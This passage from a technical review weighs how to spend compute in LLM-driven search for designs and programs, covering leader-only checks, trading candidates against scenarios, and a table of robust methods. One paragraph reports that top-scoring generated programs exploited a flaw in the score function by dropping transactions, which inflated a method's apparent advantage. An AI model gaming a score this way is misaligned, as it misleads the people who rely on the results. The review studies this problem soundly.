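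A surrogate can also reduce the number of candidate designs that need testing. Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate to the designs already tested and uses it to choose the next. *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan, 2025) compared this approach with methods that follow the gradient of drag. The adjoint method computes that gradient with about as much computation as one more flow simulation, however many design variables there are. On a simple airfoil with up to 16 variables, Bayesian optimization did about as well for the same number of evaluations. Both approaches need more computation for each added flight condition, which requires its own simulation and, with the adjoint method, its own gradient.

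### Rotating the scenarios and checking only the leaders

Drawing new scenarios in each round also saves runs if each draw covers only part of the full set. Luo and colleagues tried scoring each program on a random half of the questions. This halved the number of runs and lowered the average test score from 0.697 to 0.691 in one system and from 0.709 to 0.689 in the other.

Small draws can miss rare conditions, so the severe scenarios should stay in every round while the rest rotate.

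Another way to reduce compute is to run the demanding tests only on candidates that would become the new best. Oved and colleagues did this when they checked their logged searches for programs that had exploited the score function. If a candidate failed the check, the last program that had passed remained the one to beat. They needed about six checks per search of 200 candidates.

A short calculation explains why so few are enough. If candidates arrive in random order of quality, the k-th is the best so far with probability 1/k. The expected number of new leaders among n candidates is therefore

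1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58,

which is 5.9 for n = 200. A search that improves steadily will have more, but usually far fewer than n.

Checking only the leading candidates saves a lot when the test is demanding, as with AIChilles. At the cost Zhou and colleagues reported for a full search, checking six leaders would cost about $54, versus $1,790 for all 200 candidates. AIChilles also stores workloads that broke earlier programs and replays them on new ones, so it finds repeated weaknesses faster. In the stent study, if six of the 15 designs had been leaders, running only those six in the four extra scenarios would have cut the total from 150 CPU-hours to 78.

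This shortcut works best when designs either pass or fail. Suppose a loop ranks cooling controllers by their cost on an ordinary day and tests only the leaders in a heatwave. If controller A fails that test and controller B passes, the loop keeps B. An operator who wants the lowest worst-case cost needs controller C, but C costs 18 on an ordinary day and B costs 13, so C never takes the lead and the loop never tests it in a heatwave.

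### More candidates or more scenarios

Suppose a budget allows 1,000 runs. With more candidates, the best of them is likely to be better. With more scenarios for each, the optimizer is more likely to recognize it. Let the true quality of candidates vary with standard deviation τ, and let random noise with standard deviation σ affect each scenario's result. If both are normally distributed and independent, the winner's expected advantage over the average candidate is

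e(n) · τ² / √(τ² + σ²/N),

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal values: 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table gives the advantage in units of τ:

| σ/τ | 1,000 candidates, 1 scenario each | 100 candidates, 10 scenarios each | 10 candidates, 100 scenarios each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

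The budget should go to more candidates when candidates differ greatly and each scores similarly across scenarios, and to more scenarios when a design's results vary widely between them. The middle option is never more than about 30% below the best of the three, so it is a sensible default when σ/τ is unknown. Running all candidates in the same scenarios lowers σ, which makes it worthwhile to test more candidates.

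The formula assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of the conditions of use and that the score is a plain average. A tail average needs more scenarios than the table shows.

Counting tokens helps show when generating more candidates stops being worthwhile. Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary search, which edits earlier programs, with asking the LLM to write each program from scratch. A program written from scratch takes about a sixth as many tokens as an evolved one. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was 23% to 28%.

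The last doubling of the number of independent programs improved the best score by less than 0.5% on three of the five tasks, and by 1.4% and 3.6% on the other two. On those first three tasks, an engineer could halve the number of programs with little loss and use the saved compute to test on more scenarios. In Gallego's tests, 30% of the winning programs lost their gains when tested on one new scenario per task. The case for this trade is weaker for evolutionary search, which was still improving when the comparison ended. The main results also come from a single model, GPT-5-mini.

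In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues also found that no single way of dividing the budget between separate searches and rounds per search works for every task. On one task, the best number of rounds was well below the usual setting, so running the usual number wasted part of the budget.

More candidates also mean more chances to find a flaw in the score function, such as the one that let schedulers drop transactions. In one search, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used that exploit. AdaEvolve's apparent advantage over independent sampling on this task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02 after Oved and colleagues excluded programs that used it.

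### The methods side by side

Robust methods differ as much in the performance they give up as in the compute they use. A lower benchmark score is not always a real loss, because some of the original gain might not have carried over to real use. Tail performance can also improve without lowering the average. On six benchmarks, TAILOR's best heuristics had better tail results than human-designed robust rules, with similar or better average gains.

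The extra runs in the table are relative to scoring each design in one scenario. The percentages come from different tasks and measures, so they show how each method performed in its own tests but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Extra runs per candidate | Measured loss on the nominal score | Measured gain in bad scenarios | What must be known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test of the finished design | None during the search; 59 at the end to show a failure rate below 5% | None | None; it rejects bad designs but does not improve them | How to draw scenarios from the conditions of use |
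| Average over N scenarios | N − 1 | About 1% more drag for an airliner wing; 1.5% to 28% for a supersonic airfoil | At least 32% less drag outside a fixed list of speeds when the search sampled speeds instead | How often each condition occurs |
| Average plus spread | N − 1 | None in Cui and Niu's tests | 3% lower loss over the worst 10% | The weight on the spread |
| Worst case, solved by formula | None | Below 1% on the NETLIB problems | Constraints hold despite errors of 0.1%; some ordinary solutions failed badly at 0.01% | An uncertainty set and explicit equations |
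| Worst case over a list | N − 1 | 2% higher average loss in Cui and Niu's tests | 9% lower highest loss | Every scenario that matters |
| AIChilles in the loop, tested by Zhou and colleagues | 100 search steps | Gain over the original fell from 49.8% to 3.9% on one task and rose from 11.9% to 21.4% on another | No remaining weakness that the tool could find | Valid workloads and a trusted original program |
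| Robusta, by Karimi and colleagues | None for a new analysis; it reuses inputs that broke the original | No measurement on ordinary traffic | Largest gap 0.5% of the original's, against 14% for FunSearch | A mathematical model of the original heuristic |
| RAISE, by Liu and colleagues | About 3.6 times as many runs in total as a search without attacks | No measurement | Bin-packing waste of 1.95%, against 3.60% without attacks | How far conditions may stray from the training problems |
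| CVaR of the loss | N − 1, with N large enough to fill the tail | Almost none in Cui and Niu's tests | 5% to 6% lower loss over the worst 10% | The fraction of scenarios that counts as the tail |
| Paired CVaR in TAILOR, by Karimi and colleagues | N − 1, plus one reusable run of the original per workload | Average gain of 12.3% instead of 29.8% on one task; no loss on two others | On the first task, a 6.0% improvement over the worst 5% instead of a 9.2% loss | A baseline program and representative workloads |
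| Distributionally robust reweighting, apart from CVaR | N − 1 | No measurement | No measurement | How wrong the probabilities might be |
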